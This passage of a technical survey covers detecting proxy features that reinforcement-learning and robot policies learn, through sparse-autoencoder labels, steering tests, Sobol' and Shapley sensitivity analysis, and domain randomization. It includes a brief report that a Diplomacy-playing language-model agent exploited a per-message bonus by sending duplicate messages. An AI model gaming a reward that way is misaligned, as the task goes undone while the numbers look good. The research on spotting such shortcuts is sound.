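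1. Try four thresholds for counting the feature as active: any activity at all, or more than 10, 20 or 30% of its highest recorded value.
2. At each threshold, keep the concepts with precision of at least 0.9 and recall of at least 0.05, provided that the feature is active at least 50 times.
3. Of the remaining concepts, assign the one with the highest recall as the name.
4. Fix the name and threshold, and apply the same minimums to episodes that played no part in choosing them. The activity must also come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one.

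Suppose a feature is active on 400 vectors. The gripper is near the bowl in 380 of them and touches it in 370, so the precisions are 0.95 and 0.925. If the gripper is near the bowl on 1,900 vectors overall and touches it on 1,000, the recalls are 0.20 and 0.37. Both concepts passed, but the feature is named "touching the bowl". A designer looking for a parameter would do better to keep every concept that passed, because the agent may rely on one that wasn't chosen as the name.

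The held-out check was strictest for OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues chose names from nine tasks at twelve starting positions, then tested them at eight new positions and on a tenth task. Of the 16,384 features in the dictionary, 15 to 31 kept a decision name and 13 to 28 kept a state name at the new positions in each of three groups of tasks. The rest went unnamed. They also checked whether features named for objects in π0.5 only tracked a place in the image. The feature for a basket had a precision of 0.92, compared with 0.09 for the position of the image patch alone.

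Many features also share the same name when names come from a fixed list. For π0.5, the final set held 4,425 named features for 31 concepts. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) studies the same overlap in free text, where one explanation describes many features.

### Does the policy act through the named feature?

These checks show only that a feature and the concept it is named for occur together. For decisions about movement, Ahmed and colleagues therefore added a steering test. They held one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value at every step while OpenVLA attempted the unseen task in simulation, then counted the steps on which the arm moved in the direction implied by the feature's name.

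The test covered fourteen combinations of a movement and a group of tasks. In twelve of them, the share of steps in the named direction rose from between 0.00 and 0.25 to between 0.92 and 1.00. The other two were both downward movements, where the share rose from 0.34 to 0.68 and from 0.35 to 0.54. Holding other features at the same multiple, or applying a push of equal size in a random direction, never raised the share by more than 0.08. Where the researchers measured distance, the arm ended 5 to 22 cm from its usual course after twenty steps.

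These effects are strong, but the fourteen cases include only seven different movements, because several recur across task groups. If no feature had kept the name of a movement, the researchers steered with the feature that matched it best, as long as its precision was above one half, so some successes may come from features that failed the naming rule. Combining features that share a name can also weaken the effect. In one group of tasks, a single feature for moving backwards along one axis raised the share from 0.08 to 0.99, but the sum of all the features with that name raised it only to 0.20.

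In π0.5, features named for one direction of movement pushed the arm the opposite way. To find out why, the researchers computed which direction in the activations would increase the named movement. Every named feature they tested pointed slightly against it. Most of the twenty features closest to that direction were associated with the opposite movement, but with a precision of only 0.04 to 0.37, which was too low for the rule to name them. Holding one of these features active raised the share of steps that moved in the desired direction from 0.36 to 1.00, but the robot then failed every task.

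The naming rule can therefore discard the features that move the arm. But an error in sign matters little for choosing a parameter, because a designer who learns that the policy acts along the left-right axis would randomize the object's position to both sides anyway.

Ahmed and colleagues ran the steering test only on movements. A state concept such as "the bowl is grasped" predicts no particular action, so it has no equally simple test.

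### What a list of simulator variables can name

A name from the list is easy to trace back to a parameter because it stands for a calculation on the simulator's variables. "The gripper is near the bowl", for example, is calculated from two recorded positions, and the simulator sets one of them, the bowl's starting position, at the beginning of every episode. Ahmed and colleagues varied settings like this when they moved the objects in π0.5's tasks by up to 12 or 13 cm and turned them by up to 45 degrees, which made 30% of attempts fail. With a free-text description like "round thing close to the hand", someone would first have to work out which variables it refers to.

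Many concepts on the list still don't correspond to a single parameter. Nearness depends on several things at once, as does gripper position, for which Swann and colleagues found a feature. A concept such as "the gripper closes next" describes the robot's own behaviour, so a designer can only vary the circumstances that lead to it.

The descriptions are also limited to names on the list. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model explain the robot's failures from the named features, and the model's diagnosis matched the simulator's record in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. A mechanical rule applied to the same features did about as well. The researchers attribute the low match rate to the list, which lacked the task stages needed to tell the failures apart.

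Adding more variables doesn't help when two of them always agree. As with the probes for the dish and the cheese, both names fit every feature equally well, even on new episodes from the same generator. But unlike free-text descriptions, recorded variables at least make the tie visible, because a program can compare the two columns before anyone looks inside the network.

### Events in place of names

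A third approach is to find moments that matter in the task and identify which features change at those moments. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) takes these moments from the path of the robot's hand. A program finds the smallest set of points such that straight lines between them stay close to the path. These points, typically four to seven per attempt, tend to fall where the robot approaches, grasps or releases something. The program then groups similar points within each task by image, robot state and progress, and drops any group that appears in fewer than half of the attempts.

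The dictionary is trained in the ordinary way, without the events, which are used only to rank its features. Each feature gets a score for how well its activity around an event matches one of three shapes: a brief pulse, a step up or a step down. Jin and colleagues first subtract the average activity, so a feature doesn't score higher just because it is always strong. For OpenVLA, they also use a vision-language model to label each group of events with a phrase and a phase of the task. The labels describe the events, and they say the meaning of the individual features remains unclear.

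The event ranking was tested by setting one feature at a time to zero while OpenVLA ran in simulation. OpenVLA normally succeeded in 68.0% of attempts. Switching off a feature from the top of the ranking lowered this to 48.8% on average. Switching off features chosen for high average activity lowered it only to about 64%, and switching off random features had no effect. Sudden changes in a feature at key moments were therefore a better guide to whether OpenVLA depends on it than its average activity.

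The ranking did not work as well on π0.5. In the part of the network that processes images and instructions, removing any single feature had little effect. In the part that produces movements, removing almost any highly ranked feature brought success close to zero, whichever ranking had chosen it, so the event ranking had no advantage there. A later experiment found two features that, when amplified, made the robot lift a bowl 6 to 7 cm higher without causing failures. One of them came from the random sample.

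An event gives the designer a time, rather than a name, to use in matching features to parameters. The designer can stop the simulator when the feature changes and read every variable, including any that a fixed list would have left out. But the method detects only events that alter the hand's path. Jin and colleagues note that it would miss an object slipping, or a switch from one object to another, if the hand kept moving as before. The method may also discard a proxy that appears in fewer than half of the attempts, along with its event group.

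### From features to hypotheses about a training run

When an agent acts through text, researchers can search its transcripts for features instead of its network. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for Qwen3-235B, a language model learning Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. The dictionary came from a separate 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, which processed the transcripts while the researchers recorded its features. These features tag what the agent wrote, so they can't reveal anything that the agent represented internally but left out of its text.

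The researchers had 6,400 game transcripts from two training runs, only one of which improved, and did most of the analysis on 900 transcripts from that run. They turned the dictionary's 262,000 features into hypotheses in four steps.

1. Keep only activity on the agent's own words, and summarize each feature over a whole game, for example by its maximum or its mean.
2. Correlate each summary with the training step, to find behaviour that became more or less common.
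3. Have a language model describe the features with the strongest trends and rate how interesting each one is, then discard the dull ones.
4. Have a language model group similar features and state what each group suggests about the agent.

One group combined four features about Napoleon, empire and royal titles, and the hypothesis was that the agent increasingly adopted an imperial persona. Grouping helped because a single feature's description was often accurate but useless by itself.

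Yan and colleagues then tested the hypotheses, and the results became less favourable as the tests came closer to practical use. Three experts rated hypotheses from groups of features helpful 85% of the time, against 63% for those from single features. Language models then read two short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which came first, with and without a hypothesis to help them. Hypotheses from groups significantly improved the guesses in 26 of 29 cases, and those from single features in 9 of 20. Hypotheses that a language model had written from summaries of the games did so in only 3 of 14, although the experts had rated them most helpful. The test favours hypotheses from features, because one passage in each pair came from text where the behaviour was known to appear.

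When 32 people tried the same task on 18 hypotheses, the results varied widely. The hypothesis that the agent divides the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. One about switching into foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, partly because several passages contained none. Yan and colleagues conclude that a feature can seem interesting yet be "worse than useless" to the people who rely on it.

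The last test added ten hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained model, which scored 43.65 on average, against 38.20 without them. The paper reports ten games per condition and a clearly significant difference ($t = 2.91$). But if the spreads it gives are standard deviations, ten games per condition give a $t$ of about 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and a $t$ of 2.91 would require twenty. The test also added all ten hypotheses at once, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

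The most useful finding for a designer was a proxy reward of 0.02 for each message the agent sent during certain phases of the game. One feature showed the agent sending duplicates. A designer can trace this behavior directly to a setting, although the setting is in the reward function and not in the game. The agent had also begun writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which brought no reward. Yan and colleagues think the habit spread from the messages, but they did not test this by removing the bonus. A designer who started from the diary feature would have found no setting that rewards diary entries.

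## Matching a label to a parameter and testing the match

Several simulator settings can fit the same label. "Dish" might refer to the dish's colour, its position, or whether the generator draws a dish. Before a full training run, a designer can narrow the choice by asking three questions, each with its own test.

1. Does the parameter move the feature? The designer varies the parameter independently of the others and measures how much the feature's strength changes.
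2. Does the policy act on the feature? The designer changes the labelled thing in the environment, or the feature in the network, and measures what the agent does.
3. Does randomizing the parameter separate the feature from reward? The designer draws levels from the new distribution and counts those in which pursuing the proxy earns less than pursuing the intended goal.

The same parameter can pass one test and fail another. In Cheese on a Dish, recolouring the dish may pass the first test but fails the third, while moving the cheese away from the dish fails the first and passes the third. Measuring what changes a feature's activation is therefore mainly useful for correcting its label, so that the designer knows which object to separate from the reward.

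### Dividing a feature's variance among parameters

Sensitivity analysis is the part of statistics that asks how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each of its inputs. Here the output is the feature's strength $f$, and the inputs are environment parameters. A widely used method, Sobol' indices, writes $f$ as an overall average, plus an effect of each input alone, plus an effect of each pair, and so on. If the inputs vary independently, these pieces don't overlap and their variances add up. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, give the decomposition, which in shorter notation is

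$$\operatorname{Var}(f) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots, \qquad V_i = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i]\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i]$ is the average strength of the feature when input $i$ has a given value and all the others vary. $V_{ij}$ is what inputs $i$ and $j$ add jointly, beyond their separate effects. The first-order index of input $i$ is the share it explains alone, and the total index adds every interaction that includes it:

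$$S_i = \frac{V_i}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}, \qquad T_i = S_i + \sum_{j \ne i} S_{ij} + \dots$$

The total index is also the share of the variance that would remain, on average, after fixing every input except $i$. If $T_i$ is larger than $S_i$, the effect of input $i$ depends on some other input.

The following example is invented. Suppose that an agent trained on a game like CoinRun has a feature with strength

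$$f = 0.2c + 0.7w + 0.3cw$$

where $c$ is 1 if a coin is in view and $w$ is 1 if a long wall is in view, and each is 0 otherwise.

| Coin in view | Wall in view | Feature strength |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.2 |
| No | Yes | 0.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.2 |

In training, the coin is always beside the wall, so only the top and bottom rows occur. In those rows, $f = 1.2c$ and $f = 1.2w$ both fit exactly. A person who saw the frames where the feature is most active could label it "coin" or "wall" with equal reason.

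Suppose the designer builds levels in which the coin and the wall each appear half the time, independently. All four rows are then equally likely, and $f$ has a mean of 0.525 and a variance of 0.2169. The average strength is 0.70 with a coin in view and 0.35 without one. These two averages have a variance of $0.175^2 = 0.0306$, or 14% of the total. The average is 0.95 with a wall in view and 0.10 without one, for a variance of $0.425^2 = 0.1806$, or 83%. The remaining 3% is the interaction, because a coin adds more to the feature's strength beside a wall than elsewhere. The total indices are 17% for the coin and 86% for the wall, which add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction. "Coin" was a poor label for the feature, since its strength depends mostly on the wall.

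The same formulas fail on the training levels, where the coin and the wall each explain all of the variance, so their first-order shares add up to 200%. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) notes that first-order effects can exceed the total variance when inputs depend on each other. *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018) keeps indices that sum to 1 in such cases, but finds that one can no longer read them as contributions to the variance.

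Shapley values, which Francom and Nachtsheim describe for dependent inputs, avoid the double counting. They average what an input adds over every possible order of learning the inputs. On the training levels, whichever of the coin and wall comes first explains everything and the other adds nothing, so each gets 50%. The coefficients 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3 don't affect this result. On the levels with independent variation, the coin gets 15% and the wall 85%.

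The shares also depend on how often the designer makes each object appear. If a wall is in view in 95% of frames and a coin, independently, in half of them, the coin explains 62% of the variance of the same feature and the wall only 36%. The network hasn't changed, but the wall's presence now varies less, so it explains less of the variance. A designer who compares parameters this way should therefore use the ranges that matter for deployment and report them with the shares.

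A second complication is that the agent influences what it sees. If moving the coin makes the agent take another route, the feature may change because the agent is now in a different part of the level. To avoid this, the designer can place the agent in chosen positions and render the frames directly, instead of letting it play. This requires a simulator whose state the designer can set, like the one Atrey and colleagues used for their Atari tests.

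The amount of computation shouldn't be an obstacle. Francom and Nachtsheim demonstrate the method on a model of material strength with ten parameters, one of which alone explained about 70% of the variation. Calculating the indices directly from about 1,000 runs of the model was unreliable. They then fitted an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model, to 1,000 runs, and its indices matched those calculated directly from two million runs. They suggest 10 to 100 runs per parameter for one common kind of emulator and 100 to 1,000 for others. For a feature, one run means drawing a frame and passing it through a small network, so even the larger numbers take little computation. A feature that switches on and off abruptly may need more runs than a smooth physical model.

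*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) shows, in a similar setting, the benefit of moving one object. Several models had to learn a quantity that a person cared about, closeness to a laptop. When the only training signal came from corrections to the robot's movements, every model learned to react to the place where the laptop and a cup had started. When the person moved the laptop away, one model learned the right quantity, but two kinds of competing model still didn't. The graph-based ones reacted to too wide an area, and another could not tie the quantity to the laptop. Separating two things in the data makes it possible to tell them apart, but the model must also be able to represent the difference.

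### Testing whether the policy acts on the feature

A feature can respond to a parameter without affecting any action. To find out whether the policy uses it, a designer can change the network, as Ahmed and colleagues did when they held one feature high and watched the robot's arm, or change the environment, as Koch and colleagues did with the permeable wall. Changing the environment is usually better for choosing a parameter, because the change is itself a setting the designer might include in the randomization. It also affects every way the network might detect the object, whereas switching off one feature leaves the others working.

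Text-based agents allow a direct version of this test. In *Spurious Tool Use*, the factual questions in training usually needed a web search and came with a superficial cue, a pair of tags for the answer. The mathematics questions needed a Python interpreter. At test time, the researchers added the tags to mathematics questions, and the agent called the search tool. Adding the tags was the only change, so they caused the wrong choice.

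When the agent's state consists of separate variables, a program can run many such tests. In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) use a four-step method to look for what they call causal confusion, an agent's reliance on correlations that don't hold everywhere.

1. Find the critical states, those where the critic's estimate is higher than in any state that the agent could reach with one action. These tend to come just before a large reward.
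2. In each critical state, set one variable to a different value. Keep the altered state only if the agent has met it at most once in its recorded play.
3. Train a second network that sees a randomly chosen subset of the variables in each episode, so that it learns a separate policy for each subset.
4. Run the original policy and the subset policies from each altered state for a few steps. Flag the state if the original does much worse than one of the others.

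In any environment test, an agent may fail after a change because it relied on a correlation that the change broke, or because the change made the task impossible, for example by moving the goal out of reach. Comparing the agent with subset policies helps distinguish these causes. Every policy fails at an impossible task, so if a policy that never saw the suspicious variable succeeds, that variable is probably to blame.

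Gajcin and Dusparic tested the method in two small environments with deliberately introduced confusions. In the first, a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The agent also sees a passenger descriptor that correlates with the destination. They scrambled the destination variable during training, so the agent had to rely on the descriptor. The method found 16 critical states, tried about nine altered versions of each, and flagged four, all just before a drop-off. The agent handled pick-ups correctly because the destination doesn't matter there, so a test confined to the start of an episode would have missed the problem.

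In the second world, the agent drives behind another vehicle towards a traffic light. The confused agent had learned to copy the vehicle and ignore the light. The method flagged one of two critical states, the one at the light, when it was altered so that the vehicle ahead drove through a red light. The remedy had to be selective, because an agent at a green light still needs to watch the vehicle to avoid a collision.

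The researchers then trained a new agent for each world, scrambling the variables the agent should ignore in the flagged part of the task. In the traffic world, they also sometimes let the vehicle ahead run red lights. When they applied the method again, it flagged no states in either world.

Of these experiments, this one covers the steps from diagnosis to repair of a reinforcement learning agent most completely, but it is small. The method considered only four subsets of the taxi's five variables and three subsets of the traffic world's six. It followed each altered state for three steps in one world and one in the other, and a person decided which part of the state space needed new training. The new agents were checked with the same method that had prompted the repair. Most importantly, the input variables already had names, so nobody had to find or label a feature.

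Gajcin and Dusparic deliberately caused the confusion by randomizing the variable that the agent was supposed to use, which created a proxy. A designer who misreads a label could do the same by accident during domain randomization, and teach the agent to ignore the variable that matters.

### From a named pattern to an edited text

Work on text classifiers carries out the same sequence more fully, because a text is easier to change than a simulator. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) look for shortcuts that these classifiers use. A language model reads training examples without their categories and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text, such as one that checks whether the second of two sentences contains a negation. The program both names the pattern and detects it, so nobody has to work out later what the name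 refers to.

The program then goes through two very different filters. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that go along with a category, and checks on held-out data that the association holds. A causal filter asks whether the trained classifier uses them. One language model makes a minimal edit that removes the pattern from a text, the pattern's own program confirms that it is gone, and a second language model confirms that the meaning is the same. Ravuru and Srivastava then measure how the edit changes the classifier's probability for the associated category $y$:

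$$\Delta p = p(y \mid \text{edited text}) - p(y \mid \text{original text})$$

They count a pattern as exploited if the average falls by more than a small threshold and the fall is statistically significant.

The main test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Ten patterns passed the statistical filter, including word overlap and negation, two shortcuts that earlier researchers had documented. The causal filter confirmed nine of the ten for the model BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result for three random seeds. RoBERTa did not rely on three patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used, although both had trained on the same data. Another pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of a contradiction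 by ten (an odds ratio of 10). Neither model relied on it, so even a strong correlation in the environment doesn't show which proxy a particular network has learned.

In two collections of film reviews, the statistical filter found ten patterns each, and words of praise or blame correlated strongly with the verdict. BERT exploited none of the patterns that had enough examples for a causal test, five in one collection and eight in the other. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words are what the task measures. The edits had to preserve the verdict, so they presumably replaced a word of praise with another expression of approval. The test therefore shows that the classifier doesn't depend on one particular word, but it may still rely on praise. An edit to a game level can mislead in the same way if the agent can use another sign of the same thing.

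Each confirmed pattern then divided the training texts into groups, by category and by whether they contain the pattern, and a debiasing method balanced those groups. On HANS, a test set in which word overlap points to the wrong answer, the best method raised BERT's accuracy by 12.58 percentage points to 64.99%, while accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa, which started higher, gained 4.08 points. In a second task, recognizing toxic comments, groups built from the patterns raised the lowest accuracy of any group from 59% to 72%, about the same as a published result that used hand-labelled groups.

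It is unclear how much the causal filter contributed to the repair. For toxic comments, balancing only the nine patterns that BERT individually relied on gave 71.84% for the worst-served group, and balancing all ten gave 70.67%, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. The filter may help more by preventing useless repairs, because balancing the film reviews by patterns that the classifier didn't exploit barely changed its accuracy.

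UNMASK covers every step from naming a pattern to testing a repaired model, but it does not examine the network's internals. It finds patterns by reading the data, so it can miss shortcuts, such as topic or style, that no short program over the text can express. When several patterns occur in one text, the edit usually removes them together, so the measured effect overstates each pattern's own effect. The same problem arises in game levels whenever one setting moves two objects.

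### Testing whether randomization separates the feature from reward

The designer can often check a candidate distribution before training anything on it. In a maze, a program can compute the shortest routes to the cheese and to the dish, and compare the rewards for each. The share of levels where these rewards differ is the share that distinguishes the proxy from the goal, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is zero, the designer has picked the wrong parameter. If it is above zero, it must still be large enough to affect training. Known cases needed roughly 1% to 10%, including CoinRun, where 2% mostly fixed the agent's behavior.

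Average reward is a poor guide here. *Spurious Tool Use* borrows a measure from work on classifiers, which splits the data into groups by the correct answer and by whether the cue is present. It then takes the difference between the risk in the worst group and the average risk:

$$\Delta_{\text{spurious}} = R_{\max} - R_{\text{avg}}$$

Suppose 2% of levels put the dish and cheese apart, and an agent fails all of those levels and succeeds on the rest. Its average failure rate is only 2%, but its failure rate in the worst group is 100%, a gap of 98 percentage points.

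Levels that look random can still keep the relation that matters. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) introduces KeyChest, a grid world in which an agent loses health at every step, regains it by eating food, and collects keys to open chests for reward. A separate program records hand-written variables during play, such as the number of keys held and the agent's health. It fits a linear model that predicts each variable from the values one step earlier, and treats the large coefficients as arrows in a causal graph.

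One version of KeyChest scatters all the items at random on a small grid, and the program found the correct graph there from an agent that acted at random. Another version also places items at random, on a larger grid, but keeps the food close to a key and the chest far away. The agent then usually holds a key when it eats, and the program wrongly inferred that keys improve health. Noise made the error worse because food sometimes appeared to be in cells that had none, so "food while holding a key" predicted health better than food alone. Both versions randomize the positions of items, but only the first varies the distance between food and key independently. In the second, randomizing "item positions" would leave the false relation in place, even though it sounds like the right remedy.

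Volodin and colleagues worked around this without changing the generator. They trained the agent to produce situations that would contradict the current graph, collected new data from its play, and refitted the graph. They tried three ways of rewarding the agent.

- To test an arrow from one variable to another, such as from keys to health, they rewarded the agent for making the first high while the second was low.
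- To test a variable, they rewarded the agent for bringing it to a chosen value while changing other things as little as possible.
- To avoid choosing anything, they rewarded the agent in proportion to the prediction error of the causal model.

The useful behaviour was opening a chest, which uses up the key, and then eating without a key. On a third version with a fixed map, rewarding prediction error did best, and the median number of episodes the program needed to find the correct graph fell as the researchers allowed more interventions. On the larger random grid, the program never found the correct graph without interventions, and it succeeded more often as interventions increased.

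The two methods that target an arrow or a variable worked quickly once they had picked the right target, but they often tried wrong ones first, a problem that also arises when matching features to parameters. In more complex environments, they stopped finding good behaviour at all. The false belief in KeyChest was also in the fitted causal model. Volodin and colleagues measured how accurate the graph was, but did not show that a trained agent pursued keys because of the false belief.

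As a final check, the designer runs full training on the new distribution and then tests the agent on levels that separate the proxy from the goal. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends testing on both the ordinary settings and settings held out of training, which would also show whether the repair has reduced performance on the original task.

### Sweeping every parameter instead

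All of these tests change the environment and observe the result, so a designer could reasonably skip analysing the network. They could vary every listed parameter for the pilot agent and randomize those that make it fail. This sweep doesn't need dictionaries or labels, and it measures the agent's behaviour, which is what ultimately matters.

The number of settings to test depends on how the designer sweeps. The 16 games in C-Procgen have about 13 parameters each on average. Trying five values of each parameter separately takes 65 settings, while trying every combination takes $5^{13}$, or about 1.2 billion. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) cites this kind of growth as a reason to start from a small set of parameters chosen from prior knowledge. If the designer instead tests random combinations and fits an emulator to the results, the guidance from Francom and Nachtsheim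 would suggest between 130 and 13,000 settings for 13 parameters. That is enough to estimate the effects of single parameters and of pairs, although success or failure in one episode is a noisy signal, so each setting might need several episodes.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a sweep of this kind without looking inside the networks. They trained 298 agents in mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second object, and some mazes also contained a distractor. For an agent that has only seen red crosses, colour and shape predict reward equally well. Each test maze contained two objects, and the tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on. Each agent played 100 episodes per pair, and they recorded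 which object it reached first.

A single score per object predicted which object the agents preferred in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. The cross shape had the strongest influence and black the weakest. If the agent should pursue neither shape nor colour, these results would suggest randomizing the goal's shape before its colour. The researchers did not need to label features, because their generator builds each object from a known colour and shape.

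A pilot trained on only one stage of a longer programme could miss a proxy that the full agent carries over from another stage. In Brown and Young's study, goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even when the second goal shared no property with the first. Reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. After being fitted to agents with one stage of training, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. If such predictions held in richer environments, designers could anticipate some proxies without training a pilot. The evidence comes from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with one random seed per agent.

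The test was practical because the list of factors was short. It took 27,600 episodes per agent. With at most 200 steps each, that is up to 5.5 million steps, more than the 3 million in a training stage, though most episodes probably ended sooner. Adding a third property with five values would have given 120 objects and 7,140 pairs.

Testing agents on variations of existing games also reveals shortcuts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested trained agents on 15 variations, including simplified versions of their games. Agents that received a list of objects instead of an image coped well with colour changes but still failed most of the gameplay changes. According to the paper, domain randomization only partly protects against shortcuts, and agents still fail when irrelevant cues disappear.

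*Active Domain Randomization* points out that domain randomization needs a prescribed set of parameters, with a range for each. A sweep never varies a factor missing from that set, however many combinations the designer tries. If the generator always puts the dish under the cheese, sweeping the cheese's position moves both, so the pilot succeeds at every position and appears robust. Domain randomization in this sense also leaves the reward function unchanged, so it would miss cases like the bonus for messages in Diplomacy.

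Randomizing every parameter in the full run, without testing any first, avoids the work of testing but adds work to training, and the designer must still choose the ranges. In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) found it unclear how best to choose them.

For a simulator with a short and complete list of parameters, sweeping them with a frozen pilot agent is probably the better choice, because it takes little compute and doesn't depend on anyone reading a feature correctly. Looking inside the network becomes more attractive when the list is long, because features could suggest which parameters to test first, and when the list is incomplete, because an unexpected feature could point to a factor nobody had thought to expose. The second advantage is more important but less certain. In CoinRun, the original generator had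 no parameter for the coin's position, so a sweep would have missed the problem, but the label "coin" would not have led a designer to it either.

### Evidence for the whole chain

No published experiment appears to have run the whole chain on an agent, from a feature in a pilot's network to a retrained agent without the proxy. Searches found only experiments that cover some of the steps.

| Work | Where the suspected proxy comes from | Test of reliance | Repair | What separates it from the full chain |
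|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues, CoinRun | Knowledge of the game | Moved the coin and let the agent pass through the wall | Moved the coin in some training levels | The network's features did not lead to the parameter |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | Named input variables | Changed one variable in critical states | Trained new agents with selected variables scrambled | No internal features, and the researchers planted the flaws |
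| Volodin and colleagues | A causal graph over hand-written variables | Trained an agent to produce contradicting data | Fitted the graph again | The false belief was in the graph, not in a policy |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Patterns that a language model proposed | Edited the texts | Balanced groups of training texts | Classifiers, and no internal features |
| Brown and Young | Known colours and shapes | Paired objects in test mazes | None | No internal features and no repair |

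The closest evidence for repairs that start from a network's internals comes from image classifiers. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared ways to correct classifiers that rely on a spurious signal, using small training sets in which that signal almost always accompanied the right answer. Methods that use explanations of the network generally did better than methods that don't. The most consistent method adds altered copies of images to the training data, much as a simulator could add levels with one object moved.

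Several of the other methods need to know which images contain the spurious signal, so Delzer and Bender ran them once with true labels and once with labels from an automated tool that groups images by their attribution maps. The tool struggled when the signal was complex or when very few images lacked it. Labeling images this way corresponds to matching a feature to an environment parameter, and it was a weak point for classifiers too. The validation images contained the same correlation as the training images, which made it hard to choose between versions of a repaired model. Levels drawn from the pilot's own generator would have the same problem.

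A convincing experiment on an agent would need a correlation that the people reading the network don't know about. They would choose a parameter to randomize from a pilot agent's features, and a second team would choose one from a parameter sweep on the same pilot. A new agent would train on each team's choice, and a third would train with every parameter randomized. If all three approaches had the same computing budget, testing the agents on levels that separate the proxy from the goal would show whether reading the features had helped.

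## Proxies that can be detected but not varied by a parameter

A designer can run all of these tests correctly and still find no setting to randomize. The feature responds to something, and the pilot agent relies on it, but none of the simulator's parameters changes it. The simulator may have no control for the factor behind the feature, or there may be no single factor. The feature may have no cause outside the agent, or the designer may be unable to name it. In other cases, there may be no way to vary the factor without changing the task.

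One calculation helps to narrow this down. If $f$ is the feature's strength and $\xi$ is the list of simulator settings, the variance of $f$ splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(f) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \xi]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f \mid \xi)\big]$$

The first part is the variance that all the settings explain together, including their interactions. The second is the variance that remains when every setting is fixed, which comes from the random seed and what the agent does. In the invented example of the coin and the wall, suppose the generator has a setting for the coin but places the wall according to the seed. The settings then explain 14% of the variance, and 86% remains.

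### A factor without a control

Koch and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key and earned a reward. The game displays the collected keys in a corner of the screen. On test levels with many keys, the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the display. A programmer could move or remove the display, but the underlying Procgen game has no setting for it.

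If a factor that no parameter controls changes from level to level, the remainder in the calculation is large, even when the designer renders every frame with the agent in the same place. The remainder can be zero if the generator never changes the factor, as with the display, and the designer then has to edit a frame by hand to see the feature respond. Ordinary randomization draws values only for the listed settings, so it never moves the display from its corner.

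### A feature that mixes several factors

The feature that Swann and colleagues found for a gripper directly above its target depends on the object, the camera and the robot's last movements. A search can miss such a feature, as a simpler, invented example shows. Suppose a robot's arm starts on the left or right of a table, a bowl stands on the left or right, and a feature has strength 1 when both are on the same side and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally likely, the feature's average strength is ½ wherever the bowl is, and ½ wherever the arm is. Both first-order indices are therefore zero, so a designer who ranks settings by their separate effects would drop both, even though both total indices are 100%. A large gap between the two kinds of index indicates that a feature depends on a combination of settings.

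Randomizing every setting independently produces all the combinations, but it may produce the important ones too rarely. If the proxy and the goal lead to different behaviour only when each of five settings takes one particular value out of four equally likely ones, such levels make up about 0.1% of the total (1 in 1,024). The agents in the mazes and CoinRun needed roughly 1% to 10%.

### Conduct and history

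Some proxies are about what the agent does or has already done, such as the CoinRun policy's habit of moving right, or elapsed time in the network that had memorized the lengths of its 100 training levels. Robot policies represent such quantities too. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* reports features for the state of the robot's own arm and for its progress through the episode. It also tested whether single features indicate that the gripper has already closed once.

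To detect such a proxy in a network with memory, a designer can reach the same simulator state by two different routes and compare the feature's activations. If they differ, the feature depends on history. A network without memory computes the same activations from the same frame, so its activations can reflect history only through something visible, such as CoinRun's speed display. It can also have a constant tendency that needs no feature. To test for one, a designer can remove from view the things the agent might be heading for and see whether it behaves as before.

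Ordinary randomization has little effect on these proxies because most settings determine only how an episode begins, and the agent's own actions produce the rest. For example, an agent that always moves right will do so from any starting frame and with any wall texture.

### A feature without a name

Jin and colleagues found features that OpenVLA depends on but could not say what each one meant. A feature belongs in this category if changing it reliably changes behaviour, but every proposed label poorly predicts how strongly it activates on new frames.

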